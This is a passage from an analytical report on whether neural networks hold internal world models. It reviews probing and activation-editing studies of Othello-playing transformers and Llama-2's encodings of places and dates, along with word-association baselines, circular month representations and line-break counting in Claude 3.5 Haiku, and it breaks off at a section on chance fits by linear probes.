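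A linear probe cannot recover a disc's colour, even partially, from ownership, turn and emptiness alone. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so m averages roughly zero over both black discs and white discs. The best the probe can do is identify the empty tiles and guess the colours of the rest. About 53% of tiles are empty over the course of a game, so this strategy would be right about 53% + 47%/2, or 76%, of the time. The linear probes for black and white scored 80% in the first study and 75% in the second.

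The nonlinear probes probably read m and p separately and multiplied them. If so, they did perform part of the computation, but only the last and easiest step.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tests more directly how much of the board a probe could recover without the network. A simple predictor that is given which player placed each disc, but never simulates a flip, gets 80% of tiles right. The linear probe for black and white gets 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network computes anything beyond the placements. With the new labels, the simple predictor gets 81% and the linear probe 99%, which by Garg's calculation is 92% of the possible improvement over the predictor. This is good evidence that the network computes the effect of the flips, although a more elaborate predictor could narrow the gap. Garg's nonlinear probes for black and white achieved only 45% of the possible improvement,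 far less than those of Li and colleagues, so results from nonlinear probes seem to depend a good deal on the training procedure.

The relative labels also suit the task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) points out that the rule for a legal move depends only on which discs belong to the mover and which to the opponent. A network that stored colours would need two versions of every legality rule, one for each side's turn, while a network that stores "mine" and "yours" needs only one. Both groups also found attention heads (the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier moves) that look only at every second move, and so at only one player's moves. These heads can let the network work out who owns each disc without first working out its colour.

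The linear form also simplified the edits. Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradual adjustment with one addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the activation, d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one tile, and α sets the strength. Flipping a disc this way reduced average errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the older method (0.12). Erasing a disc, which no move in Othello can do, reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

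Adding d makes a disc black on Black's turn and white on White's, so d does not stand for "black".

### A difference in content or only in format?

One answer is that the two descriptions differ only in format. Since c = m·p and m = c·p, anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate either board into the other. When Black is about to move, "E6 is mine" is true exactly when E6 holds a black disc. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the two boards are informationally equivalent given the turn, but later layers can use one more directly than the other.

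Nanda and colleagues suggest that the choice of description may depend on the observer. In their hypothetical example, a network that computes gravitational force contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could equally call this neuron a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law.

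The other answer is that the content differs too. The same internal state occurs for a black disc on Black's turn and for a white disc on White's turn, and it is correct both times, so it can't mean "black". "The shop is on my left" and "the shop is north of the church" differ in a similar way. Both can be true at once, but only the first becomes false when the speaker turns round.

Experimenters could study this content further using games in which a player passes. Nanda and colleagues assigned ownership by whether the move number was odd or even, which matches whose turn it is only until someone passes. If White passes once, Black moves twice in a row, and from then on assigning ownership by move number and by turn gives opposite answers for every disc on the board, although the discs' colours are the same either way. They could then check which assignment the network's states match.

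The second answer is more accurate for individual tiles. It matters less for the claim that the network tracks the board, because a network that represents who owns every disc and whose turn it is has all the information that the colours would provide. Li and colleagues were therefore right that the network tracked the board, but wrong about what each state represented.

### Did the board model exist before anyone found its linear form?

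Under a format criterion that allows only linear probes, the 2022 results imply that the network had no board model and the 2023 results imply that it had one, even though its weights were the same in both studies. In the notation of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the class of probes g stayed the same while φ₁, the description of the world, changed.

Supporters of the format criterion can fairly reply that the equation for the mine/yours board held all along and that nobody had yet tested it. But if so, a failed probe shows only that the particular properties tested have no simple encoding. The network might still encode a closely related property very simply.

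Under the content-and-use criterion, the evidence was already good in 2022 because the edits worked. The simpler 2023 method only reduced the errors from 0.12 to 0.10. Relabelling a probe doesn't change the network's outputs, so the assessment under the coherence criterion stays the same.

The search for a linear format was still worthwhile because it helped researchers see how the network computes the board. A transformer activation is a sum of contributions from different components, so researchers can use a linear probe to measure how much each component adds to the result. Nanda and colleagues used this to trace how the network determines which tiles are empty. A probe distinguished empty from occupied tiles with 76.8% accuracy at the network's input and 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads had added information about earlier moves.

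### Where the network uses the board

A probe can decode the board almost perfectly from the last layers, but the network does not seem to use that information there. Hazineh and colleagues took pairs of boards that differed by the latest move. They edited the activation for the second board, one layer at a time, until the probe decoded the first board, and checked whether the network's move scores came to resemble those for the first board. On average over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no visible effect in the last two of the eight layers, although the linear probe was 99.5% accurate there. The network has probably already turned the board into move scores by that stage.

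The difference between encoding the board and using it is clearer in the smallest networks. A network with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the large network, where its accuracy was about 91%. But editing the encoded board state in one-layer networks did not change their predictions in the expected way. A network with four layers and one head responded to such edits much like the large one.

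This may be because a one-layer network computes its move scores as a weighted sum of the layer's output, and a weighted sum of tile states is too simple to apply the trapping rule in general. The network therefore has no later step that could use the board. It might use some board information within the layer, where these edits would not affect it, but the readable board at the output looks like a by-product.

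Even the large network does not always need the whole board to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe read every tile correctly with the earliest layer at which the network had the right set of legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves often came first, and did so more often as the game went on. This was also true when the probe had to be correct only on the tiles that make each move legal. Late in a game most empty tiles are legal moves, so a network can do fairly well by tracking only which tiles are empty.

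Yet when Nanda and colleagues edited the network's internal board after move 30, errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They infer that the network uses both the board and the shortcuts to find legal moves.

The network's play also becomes less reliable late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the share of probability that a network trained on random games gives to illegal moves. This share rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. The result is compatible with the 0.01% error rate that Li and colleagues found, because they counted only the top prediction. Shortcuts might explain the rise, but so might a worsening internal board state, which the probe's declining accuracy late in the game suggests.

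### The "bag of heuristics"

The network has to compute the board from the list of moves in parallel, rather than replaying the game one move at a time as a person can. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board move by move would take as many layers as there are moves, but the network has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

In 2024, researchers who traced parts of this computation concluded that the network had probably learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One rule in the first two layers is roughly that if A4 is played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should shift towards "yours". The rule is often right, because a player usually gets to place a disc on A4 by trapping the discs next to it. It is wrong when, for example, B4 is "mine". The network then takes longer to settle on the state of that tile,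 and later layers correct the error.

A second group of rules determines which moves are legal for a given board. A move is legal if, in some direction, one or more opposing discs lie next to the tile and one of the mover's own discs follows. Three lines of seven tiles extend from each corner tile, and each line can have one to six opposing discs before the mover's own, which gives 18 patterns per corner. The whole board has 1,036 such patterns. For about three quarters of them, the researchers found a neuron in one of three later layers that is active almost exactly when the board contains that pattern or another that makes the same move legal. Cao and colleagues describe related work by Singh and colleagues, who wrote a board condition for each neuron and found the neurons for the trapping rule concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

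The first group of rules supports Millière and Buckner's doubts about a globally consistent board model better than the second does. The rule about A4 is only a heuristic. But a list of all 1,036 patterns would state the trapping rule in full, one tile and direction at a time. The list would be longer than a loop in a computer program, but it would not be a heuristic, because it would be correct for every possible board.

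The finding is also consistent with the network having a board state. The early rules contribute to a shared set of tile states, the later rules use them, and edits to those states change the predictions as expected. The finding counts against the stronger claim that the network contains a compact model of how moves change the board. Nobody has found such a model, but the 2024 researchers could not rule it out.

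Some evidence suggests that the network represents changes as well as positions. Nanda and colleagues could read from its activations which discs the latest move had flipped. When they removed the signal for one flipped disc, the network's predictions shifted towards those for a board where that disc had not flipped, and errors measured against that board fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

Cao and colleagues looked at what happens after an illegal move. They distinguished moves to occupied tiles, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and tell the three kinds apart. A second method, without labels, measured the distance between activations at consecutive moves. Given one illegal and one legal move, the illegal one got the higher suspicion score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

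The network probably does not represent illegality as such. Every move in its training games was legal, so training could not have given any state the function of detecting illegal ones. On a historical theory of content like Shea's, the signal is a by-product of the network's usual processing. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the signal affects the network's predictions.

### Other networks

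In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. The reason for the increase is not obvious, because after one legal move, the second should be no harder than any other next move. The difference may come from how the researchers asked for two moves at once.

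Yuan and Søgaard also compared the internal states of pairs of models. They looked for a mapping that aligned one model's activations with the other's, and measured the similarity, with 100% being a perfect match. The scores ranged from 69% to 97%. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than probing.

That conclusion does not follow, because the comparison aligns models with each other and never with a board. The models may share only information about which tiles are empty or how far the game has gone. They had also seen only 20,000 games. After that much training on random games, Bart and Mistral predicted illegal moves 32% and 34% of the time, yet they had the highest similarity of any pair.

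*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) provides a more informative test by changing the rules. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. Suppose there are white discs on B4, C4 and D4 and a black disc on E4, and Black plays A4. Ordinary Othello turns all three white discs black, but NoMidFlip leaves C4 white. In another variant, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move to any empty tile next to one of their own discs. Chawla and colleagues trained networks on equal mixtures of two games.

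A probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the network's internal board during a variant game almost as well as a probe trained on that variant. This is not very surprising for NoMidFlip, which has the same rule for legal moves as ordinary Othello. DelFlank has a different rule, and the two probes' directions were only moderately similar (0.67, where 1 means identical), yet the ordinary probe still worked. Apparently the network keeps one set of tile states and applies different rules to it. This is closer to how people use a map than anything in the single-game experiments, because the network uses the same states for more than one task.

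In a third variant, the rules were ordinary but every tile had a new name. The probe directions for the two naming schemes were unrelated (0.03), but a single rotation made them match almost perfectly (0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions). When Chawla and colleagues applied a rotation of this kind to the activations from an ordinary game, the network predicted the corresponding moves under the new names almost perfectly. So the network had learned the same arrangement of tile states twice, with no single direction representing the same thing under both naming schemes.

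The mixture of ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip also shows how a network can handle two conflicting worlds. Many sequences of moves are legal in both games but produce different boards. A small circuit in the fourth and fifth of the eight layers estimates which game is being played, and its signal is strongest for tiles whose state differs between the two games. On ambiguous sequences, of the probability that the network assigned to moves legal in only one game, 48% went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Steering the circuit could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%.

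Work on chess supports a similar conclusion, though this report covers it in less detail. Li and colleagues built on a 2021 study in which a language model trained on chess moves seemed to track the board, judging by its predicted moves. Cao and colleagues report that later researchers read the board from the activations of chess networks and changed the next move by editing the represented board.

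In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) studied both games. From the attention pattern in the last layer, they inferred a graph of which earlier moves made later ones possible. In one Othello opening, for example, Black's second move depends on a disc that Black's first move flipped, and the graph contains that link. The network was trained on real games. When tested on random ones, it was more likely to predict a legal move if its attention pattern supported such a graph with high confidence. The graph is a "world model" in a different sense, since it represents dependencies between moves rather than the board, and each game gets its own graph. This correlation doesn't show that the network uses the graph to choose its moves.

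### The verdicts compared

| Case | Format | Content and use | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-games network, black/white labels | no with linear probes, yes with small nonlinear ones | yes | yes, on the positions tested |
| Same network, mine/yours labels | yes | yes, with a corrected account of the content | unchanged |
| One-layer network | roughly, with about 91% of tiles correct | no evidence of use | imperfect, with about 5% of moves illegal |
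| Championship network | weak, with 9.4% errors even for nonlinear probes | partly | no |
| Network trained on two games | yes | yes | only relative to the game being played |

Under all three criteria, the experiments support the limited claim that the random-games network tracks the current board state through much of the game. Under the format criterion, the evidence is the accuracy of the linear probes. Under the content-and-use criterion, it is the results of the edits, especially those to unreachable boards, and the fact that tracking the board helps the network predict legal moves. Under the coherence criterion, it is the results of the tests by Vafa and colleagues, though their compression test probably covered mostly early positions.

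The format and content-and-use criteria disagree most clearly about the one-layer network. A linear probe can decode the board from its activations fairly well, which is enough for a board model if the only requirement is a simple encoding. If use is also required, the network doesn't have one, unless further experiments show that the layer uses the board information. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would call it a world model but not a causal one. The content-and-use criterion is the relevant one for anyone who wants to control a network by editing its internal states, because editing this network's encoding of the board does not have the intended effect.

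The coherence criterion gives a different verdict on the championship network than the other two criteria do. The board state the network encodes is inaccurate but affects its predictions, so under the content-and-use criterion it can be credited with a faulty model. Under the coherence criterion it has no model of Othello, because it treats histories that lead to the same board differently and often makes illegal moves after a forced random move. The first verdict helps explain particular predictions, while the second better predicts how the network will behave in unusual positions.

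The coherence test can misjudge the network trained on two games. Two histories can lead to the same board in ordinary Othello but to different boards in NoMidFlip. A network that takes both games into account should predict different moves after these two histories, so it would fail a compression test based on ordinary Othello alone. A fair test would have to include both possible boards, and the probability of each game, in the world state.

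## Whether maps and timelines in language models are more than word associations

Othello-GPT learned from moves alone, and the rules of the game determined the board that each sequence of moves produced. A language model learns from text, which contains much geography and history, both in plain statements and in the words that tend to surround each name. For example, "Lyon" often appears near "France", and "Cicero" near "Senate". A probe that recovers a map from such a model may have found an arrangement of places inside it, or the probe itself may have converted these associations into coordinates.

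### Probing Llama-2 for places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark studied models whose only training was to predict the next word in ordinary text. They used Llama-2 in three sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and six smaller models from a family called Pythia. The probes read the activation at the last word fragment of each name, layer by layer. (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, describe this as an analysis of the models' internal weights, but weights do not change from name to name.)

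The probes used ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ(true value − predicted value)² + λΣw²

The λ term penalizes large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights could fit accidents of the names in its training set. Gurnee and Tegmark then scored the probes on other names, using R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(true value − predicted value)² / Σ(true value − average)²

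A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that gets a negative score. The table gives the results at a layer 60% of the way through each model.

| Dataset | Names | Llama-2-7B, linear | Llama-2-70B, linear | Llama-2-70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
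| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

An R² of 0.911 means that the total squared error is about 9% of what it would be if every guess were the average. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better. Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to its larger training set (2 trillion word fragments against 300 billion). Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random word fragments before the name lowered the scores.

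Nonlinear probes hardly improved on linear ones, so these results meet the format criterion's requirement of a simple encoding. But Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the scores could be misleading. If a model had one signal for each country and nothing finer, a latitude probe could weight each country's signal by that country's average latitude. It would then assign every French town the average latitude of France. The map would be in the probe's weights, as the board was in the weights of the probe for the tic-tac-toe table, while the model would contain only country labels.

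To test for this, they trained probes on every country but one and checked where the probes put the missing country. They measured the error for a place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest Llama-2 model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when a place's country was missing from the probes' training data. The probes usually put the missing country in roughly the right direction but the wrong position. Leaving out a borough of New York raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to chance, while leaving out a century of historical figures made almost no difference.

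Gurnee and Tegmark also left whole types of entity out of the probe's training data. For places worldwide, the error rose only from 0.11 to 0.15, so a probe still works fairly well on a type of place it wasn't trained on. They regard the result for missing countries as weak evidence of a map, because signals for larger or overlapping regions could also produce it.

### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the findings but not the conclusion, arguing that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". People often mention Dallas and Austin in sentences about Texas, and researchers had recovered rough geography from word statistics as early as 2009. Marcus also pointed out that the published map puts dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean.

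The computer scientist Ernie Davis, whom Marcus quotes, proposed asking the model how far a city that the probe puts in the ocean is from a correctly placed city, then checking whether the answer fits the wrong position. Davis would bet at very long odds that it doesn't, and would take that as evidence that the model is not using the map.

This is a good way to test whether the model uses the map, but the result would be hard to interpret on its own. It is the probe that places cities in the Atlantic. Regression tends to pull uncertain predictions towards the average, so the probe may place an American town too far east, in the ocean, even if the model represents its location accurately. In that case, a correct distance from the model would show only that the probe's prediction was wrong.

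Davis also complained that the recovered longitude runs from −180 to 180 without joining up at the ends. That, too, may be due to the probe, which Gurnee and Tegmark trained to output exactly this number. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, trained probes on two smaller models to minimize distance along the Earth's surface, which is continuous across the 180th meridian. The resulting map separated China and Japan, which a probe trained on plain latitude and longitude had mixed together.

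### How much word associations can predict

Marcus doubted that language models extract geography any better than older techniques. In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz tested this on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, with the same split between training and test names. He used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector computed from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. A name with several words gets the average of their vectors, and no network processes it in context.

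Averages of static word vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Llama-2-7B scored about 0.87 and 0.78, so it extracts more of this information than the older techniques do. Ambiguous names account for part of the gap, because a static vector for "London" has to cover both the English city and the one in Ontario.

Barenholtz therefore also tried entity vectors. Each Wikipedia article has its own vector, fitted to predict both the words around links to that article and the articles linked with it. These vectors are still static, but each belongs to one identified place or person. The table covers the test places that have an entity vector.

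| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

For places, the entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on R² and fall about 0.1 short of Llama-2-7B. For year of death, they score 0.80 against Llama-2's 0.82, a difference too small to be reliable. Pythia's median error for places is 1,192 km, less than half that of the entity vectors, even though their R² is about the same. Typical accuracy can differ this much at a similar R² because R² squares the errors, which gives most of the weight to the largest ones.

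Barenholtz also scored a predictor that assigns each place the average coordinates of its country. Its R² is 0.96, higher than that of any language model tested. To see how country averages can score so high, suppose that a northern country has towns at latitudes 60° and 62°, and a southern country has towns at 10° and 12°. The average latitude is 36°, and the squared distances from it add up to 2,504. A predictor that assigns 61° to both northern towns and 11° to both southern ones is off by 1° each time, so its squared errors add up to 4 and its R² is 0.998, even though it doesn't distinguish which town in either country is further north. A predictor that swapped the latitudes of the two towns in each country would still score 0.994.

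An R² of about 0.9 is therefore possible even if the model encodes only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn where the countries are. The last column of the table is a better guide. It gives the correlation between predicted and true coordinates after subtracting each country's average from both, so country labels alone would score 0. Llama-2-7B scores highest, but its scores are still low. The problem is worse for dates. The historical figures span almost 3,000 years, so predicting only the century gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding, and none of the representations orders people well within a century.

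Barenholtz concludes that Llama-2's advantage over static vectors lies mostly in putting places in the right country. But another result in the paper suggests that Llama-2 has more detail than the ordinary probe reveals. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear function of the country label could predict, then trained a new probe on what was left. Its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe on the same places. The original probe probably missed this detail because it was trained on the whole world, and distances within countries account for only about 4% of the variation. Some of the detail is also available from word statistics, since the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39 when Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors could predict.

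Barenholtz trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth. Probes on every representation failed to generalize to the held-out continent. For Llama-2-7B, the combined R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With the Americas held out, the median error in longitude was about 150 degrees. R² was also negative for the static vectors.

The static vectors suggest some of what a probe can exploit. Names of places further east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names further west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Names further south are closer to "dengue", among other words. A weighted sum of many such associations can approximate a coordinate, even though none of the words is itself a coordinate.

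Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world. The language models' advantage might come from a richer record of word associations or from something different in kind, and the comparison cannot show which. The comparison also favored the entity vectors in two ways. Each vector was already matched to a specific place or person, which a language model has to work out from the name, and the vectors came from Wikipedia, the main source of the two datasets. The study does not show whether a model uses the information a probe can read, and the largest model it included was Llama-2-7B.

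The result is most awkward for the format criterion, because if a simple encoding is enough, a file of word statistics contains a crude map of the world. Supporters of the criterion can accept this or invoke the "learned" condition, which requires the network to provide something that an equally simple function of the input does not. Static vectors are a practical way to apply that condition. More decoding of the same kind would not resolve this. Feuerstein and colleagues, for instance, recovered chronological and geographical order from the text embeddings that commercial models output, using only a direction between early and late examples, or between examples at two ends of a map, but their method also doesn't test whether the models use that order.

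### Why co-occurrence produces circles, curves and sheets

Static vectors predict coordinates and also reproduce shapes that researchers have found in language models, such as a circle for the months of the year. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain these shapes mathematically in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*.

Their starting point is a score for how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

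score(i, j) ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of each word by itself. In word vectors made by common methods, the dot product of two vectors approximates this score. Karkada and colleagues assume that, for words such as months, the score depends only on the distance between them, so January and February would have the same score as June and July. They find that this assumption holds well in real text.

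Suppose the scores between months were as follows:

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |

If the months are points on a clock face, 30° apart and one unit from the centre, the dot product of any two is the cosine of the angle between them. This gives 0.87 for adjacent months and −1 for opposite months, which are 180° apart. These dot products match every score in the table, so a method that fits vectors to the scores will arrange the months in a circle, even though nothing in the method specifies that the year repeats.

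Real scores do not follow a cosine exactly. They fall off roughly exponentially with distance, and matching them takes more dimensions. But the symmetry still determines the general form. Moving every month forward by one leaves the table of scores unchanged, so some rotation (possibly with a reflection) must carry each month's vector onto the next. In many dimensions, a repeating motion of this kind splits into separate circles. If θ is 30° times the number of the month, its vector is

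(a₁cos θ, a₁sin θ, a₂cos 2θ, a₂sin 2θ, a₃cos 3θ, …)

The first pair of numbers traces a circle once a year, the next pair twice, and so on. The sizes a₁, a₂, a₃ shrink as the frequency rises, so the yearly circle dominates, and the faster waves appear as ripples when one plots more dimensions. Years in history do not wrap around, so they form an open curve. Places vary in two directions, so they form a curved sheet. Karkada and colleagues found that word vectors and the activations of language models agree well with these predictions.

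The circle does not depend on months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the month–month scores from a table covering 25,000 words of English Wikipedia and recomputed the vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out May, which is also an ordinary verb). Their order comes from the rest of the vocabulary, because many other words follow the seasons. "Ski" goes with December more than with August, for example, and "beach" with August more than with December. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but number words were not.

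The theory also explains why linear probes succeed. A probe can approximate a straight scale by adding up waves, and each faster wave makes the approximation more accurate. Halving the squared error takes roughly twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that accuracy improved as they gave the probes more components of the activations.

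A curved map may also explain the failure on missing continents. Suppose that a place at position x has the coordinates (cos x, sin x). When x is between −0.5 and 0.5, sin x is nearly equal to x, so a probe trained on that range can use the second coordinate as its estimate of x. At x = 2.5, the same probe would give 0.6. The two coordinates together still fix the position exactly, but the probe has learned to read them in only one region. The failure therefore counts against a single straight scale across the whole world, but not against a curved map.

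Karkada and colleagues proved their results for word vectors, and the match with language models is an observation without a corresponding proof. Language models also adapt to context. In one example, the months became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month. The theory tells us where a shape comes from, and it leaves open whether a network does anything with it. (Whether a structure inherited from text can be about the world is a separate question.)

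### Does the network use the map?

As a first step, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found neurons that tracked the location or date of every type of entity in their data. They then fixed one "time neuron" in Llama-2-7B at different values while the model completed sentences of the form "… was written in 19…" for a famous song, a film and a book. The predicted decade changed in all three cases.

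They also switched off two "space neurons", one at a time, and listed the ten contexts in which the model's predictions worsened most. For one neuron, most of these contexts involved climate codes or temperatures. For the other, the word to be predicted was often "Europe". These neurons evidently help with geographical predictions, so the results are some evidence under the content-and-use criterion. But climate zones and continents are coarse groupings, and a model with regional labels and no map could also have such neurons.

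Chen and colleagues edited city activations in the middle of GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, as it completed sentences of the form "[city] is located in the country of". They moved each city's activation in 80 small steps, either towards the position that the probe would decode as the city's true location or away from it. Moving it towards that position raised accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points, while moving it away reduced accuracy to almost zero.

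Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do, which would explain the tiny gain. The collapse may show only that 80 steps in a bad direction damage an activation. They report no comparison with random noise here, although they made one in a related test, where noise had no effect. In that test, a separate classifier read the country from GPT-Neo's last layer. When they moved Tokyo to the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and its neighbours fell, but not by enough to change the answer.

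Williams reads these edits as strengthening or weakening a structural correspondence with real geography, which is the kind of evidence that success relevance requires. He also notes that Chen and colleagues varied only the match with geography, so we don't know whether a better match with patterns in the text would have helped as much. Another problem is that they asked the model to name a city's country, which requires only the country label, and Barenholtz's country predictor has exactly that. A question about two towns in the same country would test whether the model has a map or only a set of country labels.

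Davis's question about distances could do this and also test coherence. Twenty cities have 190 distances between them, but 37 numbers are enough to fix their arrangement on a globe of known size. A model that worked out its answers from one map would give distances that fit together, even if some cities were in the wrong place, whereas distances recalled separately would not necessarily fit together. None of these studies collected such answers, so they did not test the coherence criterion for maps of the world.

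The evidence is better for calendars. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circles for weekdays and months in several language models, and tests models on questions such as which month comes four months after January. The circles alone do not show that a model answers by moving round them, because GPT-2 has them too and its accuracy on these questions was trivial.

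Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B can answer many questions like "what is six months after August?" by ordinary addition, rather than by moving round the circle of months. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. To show this, they copied part of the activation in the middle of the network from one prompt into another. When they copied the relevant part from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they copied an activation from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114.

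Five months after April and eleven months after October are both September. A model that moved around a circle of months would end at the same point in both cases. Llama-3.1-8B instead first computed different sums, 9 and 21. A circular representation of the answer appeared only in later layers, after the sum.

The model does use circles to add, but they track the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and longer, which suit ordinary numbers. In one layer, 28 neurons do most of this computation, and switching them off reduced the model's accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. The model did not add with the circle of months, even though that was the most visible geometry, so inferring its method from that circle would have been a mistake. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model turns 14 into February, so the circle of months may still play a part there. They tested only one model, and only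 questions that count forwards.

The model's mistakes fit this account. For intervals of up to a year, it answered 82% of the questions about months correctly, and most errors were on questions whose answer fell in the following year. On a circle, the step from December to February is the same as the step from March to May. Even if the circle is neat, these errors are evidence against a single consistent model of the calendar under the coherence criterion.

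Spatial edits have worked better in simpler settings. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports edits to a language model's representation of the relative positions of objects in a described scene. All 100 edits for "above" succeeded, and the paper concludes that the model uses this representation when it generates text. The prompt itself describes these layouts, so they are closer to the Othello board than to a map of the world.

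The clearest case of a language model using a map-like structure involves the layout of text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives words as numbers, not as an image of the page, so it has to count the characters since the last break, infer the width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit.

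The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of its variation takes six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues identified ten features along the curve, each active over a range of counts, much as place cells are active in particular places. A linear probe reads the count with an R² of 0.985, but this nearly perfect fit did not reveal that the format was a curve rather than a straight scale.

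Further experiments showed that the model uses the curve. Removing the dimensions that contain it affected predictions mainly where a line break came next. In a line with 42 characters, replacing the activation for that count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

They also found that certain attention heads compare this curve with a second curve that represents the line width. Each head rotates one curve to line up with the other at a fixed offset, so the dot product is large only when the space left on the line falls within a certain range. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate. This computation acts on the relation between two positions, so it meets even Mallory's stricter condition for structural representation. A static vector could not support it, because a word has the same static vector wherever it falls on the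 line.

For geography, the equivalent would be a component that takes the activations for two cities and computes how far apart they are, or which is further north. Chen and colleagues changed one city at a time in their geographical edits, so they could not have detected such a component.

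## Whether a correspondence with the world can be found in almost anything

We can label three spoons A, B and C, after the three towns on the road, and say that one spoon "outranks" another when its town lies further east. The ranking of the spoons then matches the order of the towns exactly, and only the number of spoons matters.

The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) for Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough*, quotes the theorem behind the objection. Given any collection of things, one can find relations among them with "any assigned structure compatible with the cardinal number" of the collection, meaning the number of things in it. So if Russell was right, we know little more about the physical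 world than how many things it contains.

The same method turns any 39,585 distinct activations into a perfect map of the places Gurnee and Tegmark studied. It assigns one activation to each place, in any order, and counts one activation as "north of" another when its place is north of the other's. Maley's requirement that the relation be natural, such as "less than", rules this out. Newman foresaw this kind of reply, which separates important relations from trivial ones, and thought it much harder to defend. The reply also leaves a practical problem for neural networks, because even natural relations such as weighted sums allow a great deal of freedom in constructing a correspondence.

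### How much a linear probe can fit by chance

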